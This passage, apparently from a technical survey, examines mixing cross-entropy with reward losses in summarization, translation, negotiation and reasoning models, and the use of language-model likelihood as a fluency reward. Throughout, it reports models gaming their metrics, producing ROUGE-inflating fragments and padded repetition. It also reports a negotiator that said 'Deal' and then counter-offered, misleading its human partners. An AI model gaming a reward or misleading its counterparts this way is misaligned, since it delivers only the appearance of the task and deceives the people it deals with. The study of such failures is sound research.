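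Text sampled from the model soon diverges from the reference. If the model picks the reference's word half the time, only one sample in 32 still matches the reference after five words, and the news summaries used by Paulus and colleagues average 53 tokens. So nearly everything the model writes in training follows a prefix that the cross-entropy term never covers for that article.

The cross-entropy term still helps somewhat when the model continues its own text. The same parameters produce every word, so a model that learns to finish sentences after human prefixes will usually also finish them after similar prefixes of its own. The term also makes a first mistake less likely. It helps least with text unlike anything in the references, such as the strings of isolated words and full stops that training on ROUGE alone produced.

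Paulus and colleagues narrowed the gap a little by borrowing the idea behind DAD: in supervised training, they fed the model its own previous word 25% of the time. At that rate, three substitutions in a row are rare (about 1.6%), so the model's input is still mostly human text. The targets also stay the same. If the model writes "stepped" where the reference has "resigned", the next target is still "on", so the model is trained to produce "the minister stepped on monday".

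### Fixed, annealed and alternating

The translation and summarization systems above kept the mixing weight fixed, but the balance between the two terms can still shift during training. In self-critical training, a sample identical to the greedy output has an advantage of zero, so only the supervised term contributes to the update for that example. Such samples become more common as the model assigns more probability to its top choices.

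An annealed weight starts with mostly cross-entropy and gradually shifts towards the reward. MIXER's gradual handover was an early, similar method. Annealing suits a model that still has much to learn from examples. However, the cross-entropy term that keeps the text readable is weakest late in training, when the model has had the most updates in which to find ways to exploit the metric.

Training can also alternate between the two losses. Lewis, Yarats and colleagues (2017), in *Deal or No Deal?*, trained a model to bargain in English over a few books, hats and balls. Each side had private values for the items, adding up to 10 points, and the model's reward was the points it ended up with. The model first learned from 5,808 human negotiations and then practised against a frozen copy of itself. After every four reward updates, the researchers made one supervised update on human dialogues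 to keep the model from drifting from human language.

For small steps, alternating between reward and supervised updates is nearly the same as taking one step on a weighted sum of the two losses. The learning rates set the weights, at 0.1 for each reward update and 0.5 for the supervised one. Raw point scores would normally make the balance hard to judge, but Lewis and colleagues partly avoided this problem by clipping the gradients in both kinds of update at 1.0. If that limit applies to the gradient's overall length, four reward updates can move the parameters by at most 0.4 in total, however large the scores are, and the supervised update can move them by up to 0.5.

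The frozen partner also helped keep the model's language close to human usage. When Lewis and colleagues updated both negotiators, the language diverged from human usage. Two models that learn together can settle on any code that earns points, but a frozen partner has learned only from human messages, so a private code would be of little use with it.

After reward training, the model's perplexity on human messages rose modestly, from 5.47 to 5.86 (about 7%). Lewis and colleagues point out that the increase may partly reflect different bargaining choices rather than worse language. They report no run without the supervised updates, so we can't tell from this experiment how much those updates helped.

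The model's ordinary English could also be misleading. The version that also planned ahead by simulating the rest of the conversation often opened with "I agree" or "Deal" and then made a counter-offer, which annoyed its human partners. Lewis and colleagues suggest that it had learned to predict that the other side would rarely keep bargaining after such openings, because in the human data they usually come at the end of a negotiation. A supervised loss on human messages did little to prevent this, since people use the same phrases.

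### The blend in reasoning models

Mixed losses returned in 2025 in the training of reasoning models, this time to teach the model solutions that it would rarely find by sampling. The reward is now usually a check on the final answer, and the supervised examples come from a stronger model instead of from people. Those examples can disrupt the model's existing way of writing, so training needs to protect it.

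Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *On-Policy RL Meets Off-Policy Experts*, show the problem with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a chat model with 7 billion parameters. They trained it on solutions written by DeepSeek-R1, whose style is very different. Accuracy on mathematics problems fell during the first few passes through the data, then rose above its original level, and finally slipped again as the model overfitted. Their method, CHORD, replaces the separate supervised stage with a mixed loss:

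$$L(\theta) = (1-\mu)\,L_{GRPO}(\theta) + \mu\,L_{CE}(\theta)$$

In this notation, a supervised stage followed by reinforcement learning corresponds to dropping μ from 1 to 0 in a single step. Zhang and colleagues lower it gradually, from 0.9 to 0.05 over the first 200 steps, and then hold it there. They leave out the KL penalty to avoid limiting the model's performance.

μ has yet another scale here because GRPO divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the rewards in the group. If half the sampled answers are right and half wrong, every advantage is +1 or −1, and a μ of 0.1 makes the reward factor 9 times the supervised one. Zhang and colleagues compared the falling schedule with fixed values of 0.02, 0.1 and 0.5, which all did worse. The larger values hurt most, while 0.02, a ratio of 49 to 1, gave no significant improvement over reinforcement learning alone. They attribute this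 to a conflict between two styles of reasoning that a constant weight never resolves.

Other methods adjust the balance automatically:

- SRFT uses entropy, which measures how spread out the model's next-word probabilities are. According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), since updated, the supervised weight is 0.5e^(−H) and the weight on successful samples is 0.1e^(H), where H is the entropy. At H = 0 the supervised weight is five times larger. The two are equal at H = 0.8, and beyond that the model's own successes count for more.
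- HPT, which the same survey describes, sets the blend by the average reward. Zhang and colleagues tried a rule of this kind, μ = max(0, τ − mean reward), which switches the supervised term off once the reward reaches a threshold τ. It worked, but only after heavy tuning.
- SASR alternates, as the negotiation model did, but chooses each step at random and favours supervised steps when the model's outputs are unlike the expert's.
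- LUFFY has no separate supervised loss. It places expert answers in the group of samples that GRPO compares.

Results in *SRFT* (Fu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) support combining the losses in one stage. On five mathematics benchmarks, reinforcement learning alone brought a 7-billion-parameter model to an average of 49.4%. Supervised training afterwards cut this to 37.4%, and adding a KL constraint to that second stage recovered less than a point. Training with cross-entropy alone on another model's text can evidently undo much of what a model has learned from a reward. The usual order, supervised training first, reached 52.5%, and the single-stage method, SRFT, reached 59.1%.

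The second version of CHORD multiplies the supervised loss on each expert word by p(1 − p), where p is the probability the model currently gives that word, and keeps μ fixed at 0.1. The table gives accuracy in per cent and the average length of the mathematics answers in tokens. The expert's answers averaged 6,132 tokens.

| Training | AMC (mathematics) | AIME 2025 (mathematics) | MMLU-Pro (general reasoning) | Answer length |
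|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 43.8 | 6.7 | 24.7 | 659 |
| Reinforcement learning only | 52.1 | 8.5 | 45.8 | 1,423 |
| Best supervised start, then reinforcement learning | 58.4 | 16.3 | 51.3 | 4,830 |
| CHORD, falling μ | 60.8 | 17.9 | 43.3 | 6,081 |
| CHORD, fixed μ with word weights | 62.5 | 17.2 | 56.2 | 2,444 |

With the falling μ, the model improved in mathematics but adopted the expert's long-winded style almost entirely, and its MMLU-Pro score fell below that of reinforcement learning alone. With the word weights, it kept the gains in mathematics, wrote answers less than half as long, and scored 12.9 points higher on MMLU-Pro. The last two rows differ in μ as well as in the word weights, so the weights may not account for all of the improvement. Length is also the closest thing to a measure of style in these results, and it is a poor measure of how readable the answers are.

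Plain cross-entropy pushes an expert word's score up in proportion to 1 − p, where p is the model's probability for that word, so the least likely words get the strongest push. If training treats the weight as a constant, the push becomes p(1 − p)², which peaks at p = 1/3. For a word with a probability of 0.01, the push drops from 0.99 to 0.0098. The model therefore learns little from expert words it rates as very unlikely and most from those it already gives a moderate probability.

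This weighting makes sense when the model's own habits are worth keeping and the expert's are not, but it would be the wrong design for guarding against a flawed metric. If training on ROUGE had lowered the probability of a needed verb to 0.01, plain cross-entropy would push hard to raise it again, while the weighted version would barely push.

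## What did mixing cost in score and gain in readability?

Paulus and colleagues ran the most direct test of a mixed loss. They trained a summarization network with cross-entropy alone, with a ROUGE-L reward alone, and with the mixed loss, and had people rate the summaries. Both reward-trained models started from the supervised one, so they differed only in whether the cross-entropy term stayed in the loss. Keeping the term removed a large part of the ROUGE gain, but raters found the mixed-loss summaries the most readable of the three and the reward-only summaries the least.

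### The price in ROUGE

The ratings cover 100 random test articles from CNN/Daily Mail, a collection of news stories with short human-written summaries. Five raters on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, scored each summary from 1 to 10 for readability (how well written it was) and relevance (how well it captured the important parts of the article). They saw the summaries side by side with the article and did not know where each one came from. The ROUGE scores cover the full test set of 11,490 articles.

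| Training | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 | ROUGE-L | Readability | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy only | 38.30 | 14.81 | 35.49 | 6.76 | 7.14 |
| Reward only | 41.16 | 15.75 | 39.08 | 4.18 | 6.32 |
| Mixed loss | 39.87 | 15.82 | 36.90 | 7.04 | 7.45 |

Training on the reward alone raised ROUGE-1 by 2.86 points, while the mixed loss raised it by 1.57. Mixing therefore lost 1.29 points, or 45% of the gain. On ROUGE-L, the score used as the reward, it lost 2.18 of the 3.59 points gained, or 61%. Readability was 2.86 points higher with the mixed loss than with the reward alone, and relevance was 1.13 points higher.

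Mixing did not lower ROUGE-2. Cutting sentences into fragments breaks up the word pairs that ROUGE-2 counts, but ROUGE-L doesn't penalise those breaks. Some of the ROUGE-L points lost through mixing had probably come from the fragments.

Mixing lowered ROUGE-1 and ROUGE-L much less on a second collection, of *New York Times* articles and their abstracts. The reward-only model scored 47.22 on ROUGE-1 and the mixed model 47.03, so mixing lost 0.19 points of a 2.96-point gain. On ROUGE-L it lost 0.17 points of a 2.86-point gain. The mixed model again had the higher ROUGE-2, at 30.72 against 30.51.

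This may be because the reward-only model found less to exploit in these articles, leaving the supervised term little to correct. Or the supervised term may have been too weak to restrain the model. The abstracts average 40 tokens, shorter than the CNN/Daily Mail summaries, and the same mixing weight restrains a model less on short texts. Human ratings could have shown which explanation is right, but Paulus and colleagues collected them only for CNN/Daily Mail.

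### What the raters were reading

For the article about Jenson Button, the mixed model's summary scored 44.00 on ROUGE-1, compared with 50.00 for the reward-only summary. But it had four complete sentences and no fragments such as "Button has out-qualified." One of the sentences, "Button was his team mate in the 11 races in Bahrain", is grammatical but makes no sense, and the article is about Button failing to start the race there. The raters didn't score accuracy separately, so the ratings don't show how common such errors were.

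The mixed model also scored 0.28 points higher for readability than the supervised model, but this lead is less certain than its lead over the reward-only model. Paulus and colleagues give no error margins. *Improving Abstraction in Text Summarization* (Kryściński, Paulus and colleagues, 2018) repeated the design with 100 summaries per system and five raters, and its 95% confidence intervals were between ±0.16 and ±0.19. If the earlier ratings were about as noisy, chance would be an unlikely explanation only for differences above roughly 0.25 points, and 0.28 is barely above that. It is safer to conclude that mixing brought readability back to the supervised level while keeping part of the ROUGE gain.

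The decoding method, as well as the mixed loss, helped keep these summaries readable. At test time, all three models used beam search, which extends several partial summaries in parallel and keeps the most probable ones. Paulus and colleagues added a rule that set a word's probability to zero if it would complete a trigram (a run of three words) already in the summary. Human summaries almost never repeat a trigram, so the rule removes repetition, a common fault, with almost no harm to the summaries.

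Li, Lei and colleagues (2019), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Distributional Semantic Rewards for Abstractive Summarization*, left this rule out to see what training alone produces. They used the same mixed loss, with the same weight, on CNN/Daily Mail, and 66.8% of the five-word runs in the resulting summaries were repeats. The rule may not account for the whole difference, because their network was different and the one built by Paulus and colleagues also had an attention mechanism meant to reduce repetition. Still, the mixed loss was one of several safeguards in the system that scored 7.04 for readability.

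The result also depends on using ROUGE-L as the reward. Using ROUGE-2 instead made the summaries run to the length limit, and blocking repeated trigrams can't fix that.

### A higher BLEU score that raters did not notice

Wu, Schuster and colleagues at Google kept the supervised term in their translation model's loss throughout training. Their results therefore show how much adding a reward can improve the score, but not how much mixing lowers it compared with training on the reward alone. The single-model scores in the table are averages over eight models, and each ensemble combines the predictions of eight models.

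| System | BLEU, supervised only | BLEU, after mixed-loss training | Human rating, supervised only | Human rating, after mixed-loss training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English–French, single model | 38.95 | 39.92 | – | – |
| English–German, single model | 24.67 | 24.60 | – | – |
| English–French, ensemble | 40.35 | 41.16 | 4.46 | 4.44 |
| English–German, ensemble | 26.20 | 26.30 | – | – |

The ratings come from people fluent in both languages, who compared translations of 500 sentences on a scale from 0 to 6. A 4 meant the translation kept most of the meaning but might have some grammar mistakes, and a 6 meant it was perfect. Human translations averaged 4.82. An older phrase-by-phrase system averaged 3.87 and had a BLEU score of 37.0.

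Between the older system and the supervised ensemble, BLEU rose by 3.35 points and the rating by 0.59, or about 0.18 per BLEU point. At that rate, the 0.81-point BLEU gain from reward training should have raised the rating by roughly 0.14, but the rating fell by 0.02.

Wu, Schuster and colleagues offer three possible reasons: 500 sentences may be too few, the BLEU gain may be too small for people to notice, or BLEU may not match what people value in a translation. The first two are plausible for a difference of 0.14. The third, if true, would contradict the estimate's assumption that a BLEU point gained by training on a BLEU-like score is worth as much as one gained by building a better translator.

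Changing how the system searched for translations produced part of the same gain without a reward. On the development sentences, when the system searched for the most probable translation, reward training raised BLEU from 30.3 to 32.0. After the team adjusted the search to stop favouring short translations and to penalise those that skipped parts of the source sentence, the supervised model scored 31.4 and the reward-trained model 32.2. The advantage of reward training shrank from 1.7 points to 0.8, apparently because much of what the model had learned from the reward was to translate the whole sentence and then stop.

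The reward training took about three days for English–French, on top of six days of supervised training. When the team moved on to Google's much larger datasets, they left it out, because the ratings had led them to doubt that it improved anything except BLEU. The system they reported as making 60% fewer errors than Google's previous translator therefore had no reward training.

Unlike the ROUGE-only summaries, the refined translations were not noticeably worse than the supervised ones. The supervised term may be the reason, but there was no reward-only model to compare against, so it is equally possible that training on GLEU alone would not have harmed sentences of this length.

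### Sweeping the mixing weight

Paulus et al. and the Google team each report results for a single mixing weight. Trying a range of weights would show how score and readability change as the supervised share increases. Two translation studies tested a range of weights for their effect on score.

Wu, Tian and colleagues got their best BLEU with a weight of 0.3 on cross-entropy. In *Classical Structured Prediction Losses for Sequence to Sequence Learning*, Edunov, Ott and colleagues (2017) tuned the weight on held-out sentences and also arrived at 0.3. The table gives their BLEU scores on test sentences.

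| Study and language pair | Cross-entropy only | Reward only | Best mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wu, Tian and colleagues, English–German | 27.02 | 27.23 | 27.48 |
| Wu, Tian and colleagues, English–Chinese | 34.12 | 34.47 | 34.63 |
| Wu, Tian and colleagues, Chinese–English | 24.29 | 24.72 | 25.04 |
| Edunov and colleagues, German–English | 32.21 | 32.45 | 32.85 |

In translation, mixing raised scores, making the gain over the supervised model about 1.5 to 2.7 times as large as it was without mixing. On Chinese–English, however, training with cross-entropy on additional machine-translated text raised BLEU by 1.84 points, more than twice as much as the best mixture did.

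Edunov and colleagues used a reward loss called expected risk, which suggests one reason why cross-entropy helps. For each source sentence x, the model produces a set U of candidate translations, five in this comparison. The loss is their average cost, weighted by probability:

$$L_{risk}(\theta) = \sum_{u \in U} \big(1 - \text{BLEU}(u)\big)\,\frac{p_\theta(u \mid x)}{\sum_{u' \in U} p_\theta(u' \mid x)}$$

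Because of the division, only the candidates' probabilities relative to each other matter. If two candidates have probabilities of 0.02 and 0.01, the loss stays the same when these fall to 0.0002 and 0.0001, and the missing probability can go to any other sentence, good or bad. Cross-entropy prevents this because it rewards a high probability for the reference. Edunov and colleagues saw a similar failure when they added the human reference to the candidate set. The model learned to give almost every sentence a low probability, with the reference slightly ahead, and the candidates it generated became useless for training.

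They also tried two other ways of combining the losses. The first used the reward loss on a training example only if the model's supervised loss on that example was no worse than a frozen supervised model's, and otherwise used the supervised loss. It scored 32.79, effectively tied with the weighted sum, since repeated runs of the same method in a related comparison had a standard deviation of up to 0.1. The second chose between the two losses at random for each example and scored 32.61. Including the supervised loss seems to matter more than how it is combined with the reward loss.

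Edunov and colleagues found the same pattern on a headline task, where the texts are also short. Compared with training on the reward alone, mixing raised held-out ROUGE-1 from 36.59 to 36.67, ROUGE-2 from 17.34 to 18.05, and ROUGE-L from 33.66 to 33.98.

Li and colleagues trained models on ROUGE-L with and without cross-entropy on both headlines and longer summaries. Mixing in cross-entropy reduced a 1.96-point gain by 0.01 points on headlines and a 4.43-point gain by 0.82 points, or 19%, on CNN/Daily Mail. The two large reductions, this 19% and the 61% reported by Paulus and colleagues, both occurred on CNN/Daily Mail, where raters also found that training on ROUGE alone had badly damaged the text. These results fit the explanation that cross-entropy removes points a model gained by exploiting the metric rather than by writing better text, and otherwise lowers the score only slightly or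 even raises it.

None of these sweeps measured readability, so these studies don't show how it changes with the mixing weight, which is the relationship that matters most. Wu, Tian and colleagues and Edunov and colleagues report no human ratings. Scialom, Lamprier and colleagues (2019), in *Answers Unite! Unsupervised Metrics for Reinforced Summarization Models*, collected ratings and trained some of their models with reward weights of both 0.5 and 0.9984, but they published only the better results, from 0.5. Paulus, Li, Kryściński and colleagues also had no system rated at more than one mixing weight.

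### Does a better reward need less anchoring?

If a model writes badly because ROUGE is easy to exploit, training on a metric that is harder to exploit should require less cross-entropy to keep the text readable. Li and colleagues tested this by replacing ROUGE-L with BERTScore and then removing the cross-entropy term.

BERTScore compares words by meaning instead of spelling. BERT, a pretrained language model, turns each word of a text into a vector that depends on the words around it. For every word in the reference, BERTScore finds the most similar vector in the output, and the average similarity is the recall. Matching the output's words to the reference in the same way gives the precision, and the F1 score combines the two. A synonym can therefore score nearly as high as an exact match. Broken grammar can lower the score because it changes the context of nearby words. In one example from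 Li and colleagues, a headline ended "vote yes to euro euro". The repeated word lowered BERTScore from 96.63 to 95.05 but left the reported ROUGE score at 93.47.

Adding cross-entropy to BERTScore training barely lowered the model's BERTScore, from 67.06 to 67.02 on headlines and from 66.93 to 66.64 on CNN/Daily Mail. Both models, with and without cross-entropy, also had higher ROUGE-L scores than the supervised model. By contrast, training on ROUGE alone lowered BERTScore well below the supervised level on both tasks.

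For each of 500 items, Li and colleagues asked Mechanical Turk raters which of two summaries was more fluent. One summary in each pair came from the model trained with ROUGE-L and cross-entropy.

| Model and task | Rated more fluent | Rated less fluent | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERTScore with cross-entropy, headlines | 40.2% | 19.6% | 40.2% |
| BERTScore alone, headlines | 45.4% | 28.8% | 25.8% |
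| BERTScore with cross-entropy, CNN/Daily Mail | 55.8% | 28.5% | 15.6% |
| BERTScore alone, CNN/Daily Mail | 54.0% | 31.7% | 14.3% |

Li and colleagues conclude that BERTScore does not need cross-entropy to produce readable text. The ratings support the weaker claim that BERTScore alone is enough to avoid the collapse seen in the ROUGE-only summariser, since raters preferred the BERTScore-only model to one trained with the supervised cross-entropy term. But adding cross-entropy to BERTScore seems to have helped slightly. The share of wins exceeded the share of losses by 20.6 percentage points on headlines and 27.3 on CNN/Daily Mail with cross-entropy, compared with 16.6 and 22.3 without it. These small differences are only suggestive, because raters never compared the two BERTScore models directly.

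The ROUGE model was also a weak baseline on CNN/Daily Mail. Two thirds of the five-word runs in its summaries were repeats, compared with 22.0% for BERTScore alone and 26.0% for BERTScore with cross-entropy. A rule against repeated trigrams would have removed much of this disadvantage. The raters also didn't see summaries from the purely supervised model, so their judgments don't show whether BERTScore training made the writing better or worse than it was before.

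A new reward can also be easier to exploit than the old one. Kryściński and colleagues wanted summaries that paraphrase, because existing systems copied long passages from the article. They added a novelty reward, equal to the share of the summary's trigrams that do not occur in the article, multiplied by the summary's length relative to the reference. The total reward was 0.9 times ROUGE-L plus 0.1 times novelty. They kept Paulus and colleagues' mixing weight and the rule against repeated trigrams.

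In the version without an added language model, the novelty reward raised the share of new trigrams as intended, from 24.2% to 39.9%. ROUGE-L barely moved, from 38.13 to 38.06, while ROUGE-2 fell from 16.62 to 15.84. However, the reward gives nonsense the same credit as a paraphrase. When Kryściński and colleagues inserted random words into the supervised model's summaries, the share of new trigrams rose by about a point. Only ROUGE, the cross-entropy term, and the language model built into the final system's decoder could keep the new phrases sensible.

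Raters gave that final system 6.35 ± 0.19 for readability, while two summarisers by other teams scored 6.76 and 6.79. The relevance scores were too close to separate the systems. The loss in readability is modest, much smaller than the drop to 4.18 under ROUGE alone. It may not be a failure of the cross-entropy anchor, because the other two systems copied over 90% of their trigrams from the article, and a journalist's sentences are already readable. Kryściński and colleagues trained no model without cross-entropy, so their results cannot show how much worse the novelty reward alone would have made the text.

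Scialom and colleagues designed a reward to predict human ratings. They took sentences from the article, blanked out a name in each, and had a question-answering model fill in the blank using only the summary. One score measures how well the answers match the missing names, and the other is the probability the model assigns to the correct answer. A summary scores well if it contains the important facts in a form that a model trained on ordinary English can use.

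They chose the weights using ratings that Paulus and colleagues had collected. ROUGE-L had a rank correlation of only 0.13 with readability in those ratings, compared with 0.33 for the question-answering model's confidence. A third of the summaries came from the model trained on ROUGE-L, which scored high on ROUGE but read badly, so this sample is especially unfavorable to ROUGE. A regression on the ratings gave a reward of 0.86 × ROUGE-L + 2.27 × confidence + 0.64 × answer match. They also tested a version that weights all three equally.

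Three English speakers then rated summaries of 50 articles from each model.

| Model | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-L | Readability | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human-written summaries | – | – | 7.27 | 7.40 |
| Supervised model | 42.24 | 37.44 | 7.07 | 5.82 |
| ROUGE-L reward | 45.62 | 41.60 | 2.14 | 5.48 |
| Three scores, equal weights | 43.36 | 38.33 | 5.94 | 6.34 |
| Three scores, learned weights | 42.71 | 37.94 | 6.96 | 6.21 |

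Including a cross-entropy term in the loss does not guarantee readable text. Scialom and colleagues say that all their reward-trained models used a mixed loss, yet their ROUGE model had the worst readability of any mixed-loss model in these studies. Its summaries began sensibly and then turned into meaningless text, much like the reward-only summaries that Paulus and colleagues had seen. Its ROUGE-L score rose by 4.16 points, more than the 3.59 that Paulus and colleagues gained with no supervised term, which suggests that cross-entropy did little to restrain the model. Scialom and colleagues do not give the mixing weight for this run. If it was the usual 0.9984, then the same setting gave a readability of 7.04 in one network and 2.14 in another.

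The model with learned weights was about as readable as the supervised one and significantly more relevant. Scialom and colleagues took this as a sign that a better reward makes cross-entropy unnecessary for readability, and cited the fact that they could lower γ, the weight on the reward, from 0.9984 to 0.5. But lowering γ gives cross-entropy more weight. At 0.9984, the reward loss counts 624 times as much as cross-entropy, and at 0.5 the two count equally. Their reward has a somewhat larger scale, with a maximum of about 3.8 instead of 1, but this offsets only a small part of the change. Cross-entropy therefore had far more influence on the question-answering models than on the summariser of Paulus and colleagues, and this could explain the models' readability as well as the better reward could.

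The two question-answering models allow a fairer test of the reward because they share the same mixing weight, γ, and the same three reward components. ROUGE-L makes up a third of the total weight in one and 23% in the other. The model with less ROUGE-L scored a full point higher for readability, a statistically significant difference. So with γ fixed, a better reward produced more readable text.

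Scialom and colleagues also reduced their use of cross-entropy so that they could train on articles without reference summaries, which the question-answering scores don't need. In three further runs, such articles made up half of the training data, and that half had no cross-entropy loss. Readability fell from 6.96 to 6.60 when the extra articles were social-media posts, and to 6.40 when they were news articles from the validation set. With articles from the test set it was 6.89, which is not a significant change. These runs also doubled the weight of ROUGE-L on the other half of the data, which may have contributed to the drop. With this reward, removing cross-entropy from half of the training data lowered readability by at most 0.56 points, but no run removed it completely.

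## Can a language model's likelihood serve as a fluency reward?

A fluency reward uses a second language model, trained on human text and then frozen, to compute how probable the generator's finished output is. Training adds this score to the task reward. Unlike a mixed loss, this doesn't require a human-written reference for every input. The score also covers what the generator writes after its own mistakes, which the supervised part of a mixed loss never trains. It depends on word order, unlike DeepSeek-R1's language-consistency reward, which only counts words in the right language.

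Training usually improved the score, but human ratings of fluency rose slightly at best, and in one experiment they fell.

### From a probability to a reward

Yuan, Wang and colleagues (2017), in *Machine Comprehension by Text-to-Text Neural Question Generation*, trained a network to write a question when given a passage and the answer. Their fluency reward for a question y of T tokens is its negative perplexity:

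$$R_{PPL}(y) = -\exp\Big(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p_{LM}(y_t \mid y_1,\dots,y_{t-1})\Big)$$

The scoring model p_LM was a recurrent network trained on more than 80,000 questions written by people, taken from SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia passages. Yuan and colleagues note that Zhang and Lapata proposed a language-model fluency reward for sentence simplification at the same time. In *Exploring Question-Specific Rewards for Generating Deep Questions*, Xie, Pan and colleagues (2020) also used negative perplexity, with a scoring model built from BERT.

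Negative perplexity has no lower limit, so a single improbable word can greatly reduce the reward. Suppose the scoring model gives each word of a ten-word question a probability of 0.2, and we then replace one word with a rare name that has a probability of 0.0001. The table shows how this changes three possible rewards.

| Reward | All ten words at 0.2 | One word at 0.0001 |
|---|---|---|
| Negative perplexity | −5.0 | −10.7 |
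| Negative log-perplexity | −1.61 | −2.37 |
| Average word probability | 0.20 | 0.18 |

Xie and colleagues subtracted a fixed baseline of −10 from the reward. In this example, the first question would have an advantage of +5 and the second −0.7. The rare name alone would make the update lower the question's probability instead of raising it.

Laban, Hsi and colleagues (2021), in *The Summary Loop*, used the milder log-perplexity and rescaled it:

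$$\text{Fluency}(y) = 1 - \frac{\log \text{PPL}(y) - LP_{low}}{LP_{high} - LP_{low}}$$

They chose the two constants to suit their language model, so that the score usually falls between 0 and 1.

Other researchers reward each word separately. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning for Unsupervised Controlled Text Generation* (Upadhyay, Sudhakar and Maheswaran, 2022) does this for style transfer, such as turning a negative restaurant review into a positive one, without paired training examples. Each word's fluency reward is its probability given the words before it. This avoids MIXER's problem of giving good and bad words the same credit. But when crediting a word, the method ignores the rewards of later words, so a likely word is not penalized for forcing an awkward continuation.

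Wu, Ren and colleagues (2019), in *A Hierarchical Reinforced Sequence Operation Method for Unsupervised Text Style Transfer*, built a system that edits a sentence one word at a time. When it inserts or replaces a word, the reward is the average of the word's probabilities under two language models, one running forwards through the sentence and the other backwards. The researchers added a classifier's score as a second reward because the language models did not capture style well enough.

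A masked language model such as BERT predicts a word from the words on both sides of it. Gholipour Ghalandari, Hokamp and Ifrim (2022), in *Efficient Unsupervised Sentence Compression by Fine-tuning Transformers with Reinforcement Learning*, trained a model to shorten sentences by marking each word as keep or delete. Their fluency reward is the average raw score that a masked model gives the remaining words. A masked model normally predicts each word with that word hidden, but they left every word visible to save time and found that the estimates were still good. On a development set of 280 sentences, training with the masked model's rewards gave an F1 of 0.565 against the reference compressions, compared with 0.546 for a left-to-right model of about the same size.

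### Adding scores and multiplying them

Most of these systems use a weighted sum of the fluency reward and the task reward. The invented scores below show the risk. Both rewards run from 0 to 1 and have equal weight.

| Output | Task | Fluency | Average | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A decent summary | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| A string of keywords | 0.95 | 0.30 | 0.63 | 0.53 |
| A smooth platitude | 0.30 | 0.95 | 0.63 | 0.53 |
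| Every keyword, no grammar | 1.00 | 0.05 | 0.53 | 0.22 |

Both the keywords and the platitude get a higher average than the decent summary, because a gain of 0.1 in one score always makes up for a loss of 0.1 in the other, however low the other already is. The geometric mean is the square root of the product of the two scores, so it depends on proportional changes. Halving the fluency score cancels a doubling of the task score, and a fluency score near zero makes the combined score low even when the task score is high.

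Upadhyay and colleagues weighted style at 2, content at 1 and fluency at 0.5. The style reward for a word that carries the style is the classifier's probability of the target style, minus 0.5. Raising that probability from 0.5 to 0.75 therefore adds 0.5 to the word's total reward, the most its fluency term can contribute.

As with a mixed loss, the weights on combined rewards mean little unless the scale of each reward is known. Yuan and colleagues combined negative perplexity, weighted 0.25, with the accuracy of a question-answering model, weighted 0.5. If accuracy runs from 0 to 1 and perplexity is not rescaled, a 2-point change in perplexity affects the total reward as much as a change in accuracy from 0 to 1. But training raised accuracy and made perplexity slightly worse, so the two rewards were probably on more similar scales.

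Xue, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Flow of Spans*, multiply instead. Their reward for a text y that continues a prefix c is

$$R(y) = p_{LM}(y \mid c)^{\alpha}\; p_{PM}(y)^{1-\alpha}, \qquad 0 < \alpha < 1$$

The second factor comes from a preference model trained to score human writing above the generator's own text. The logarithm of this product is a weighted sum of log-probabilities, so a gain in one factor can still offset a loss in the other. The difference is that, as either factor approaches zero, offsetting further losses takes ever larger proportional gains in the other.

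Length complicates this because p_LM is the probability of the whole text, which is the product of its words' probabilities. If each word in a 20-word text is twice as probable, p_LM rises by a factor of 2²⁰, or about a million. With α at 0.5, the preference score would have to be a million times lower to cancel that. The preference model therefore has much influence on the result only if α is small or the likelihood is averaged over the words.

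### What likelihood misses

The total log-probability of a text falls with every added word, so it favours short outputs. Dividing by the number of words removes this bias but lets a generator raise its reward by padding. For example, ten words with a probability of 0.1 each have a perplexity of 10. If the generator adds ten more words that repeat an earlier phrase, and the scoring model gives each a probability of 0.8 because the phrase has appeared before, the perplexity drops to 3.5 and the reward improves, although the repetition adds no information.

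Likelihood is also higher for common wording. A precise name or figure is often less probable than a vague phrase, even when the reader needs it. Human writers don't always choose the most probable words, and a collection of human-written news headlines averaged only 0.479 on the fluency score that Laban and colleagues devised. A headline about a football club signing a Brazilian defender scored 0.16, while one about Carlos Ghosn's first public appearance since his arrest scored 0.75, so an unusual name does not always mean a low score. They note that the high-scoring headlines use more standard grammar. All the headlines were professional work, but a generator that maximises the score will move towards the more predictable kind.

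The scoring model usually doesn't see the input either. For an input x and an output y, Bayes' rule gives

$$\log p(y \mid x) = \log p(y) + \log \frac{p(x \mid y)}{p(x)}$$

A supervised summariser or question generator learns log p(y | x), which is the sum of log p(y) and a term measuring how specific the output y is to the input x. A fluency reward includes only log p(y), so "what happened next?" gets the same score for every passage.

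Finally, the scoring model makes mistakes. Xie and colleagues give two questions with the same fault, a name repeated after the question mark. The question about Dan Smith's year of birth received a high fluency reward, while the one about Kenji Mizoguchi's received a low one. They attribute the difference to Mizoguchi's name being rarer. The scoring model also gave a high reward to a question about the year in which a music company "was born".

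As with BLEU, such mistakes matter more when a generator learns from the score than when the score only ranks finished systems. The scoring model was trained on human writing, so its probabilities may be least reliable on the strange texts a generator produces.

### The score improved, but did the questions?

Yuan and colleagues trained their question generator with cross-entropy and then with three different rewards, keeping the supervised loss throughout. The answer score is the F1 overlap between the intended answer and a question-answering model's answer.

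| Training | BLEU | Answer score | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy only | 10.2 | 65.3 | 175.7 |
| Fluency reward | 9.2 | 61.1 | 155.6 |
| Answer reward | 10.5 | 74.2 | 300.9 |
| Both rewards | 9.2 | 70.2 | 183.1 |
| Human-written questions | – | 70.5 | 87.7 |

The fluency reward lowered perplexity by 20 points but made the questions harder to answer. A simpler supervised network had an even lower perplexity, 153.2, despite a BLEU score of 4.9 and an answer score of 45.6. Yuan and colleagues describe one of its questions as well-formed but vague. Their own network used rarer, more specific words, which helped identify the answer but raised perplexity.

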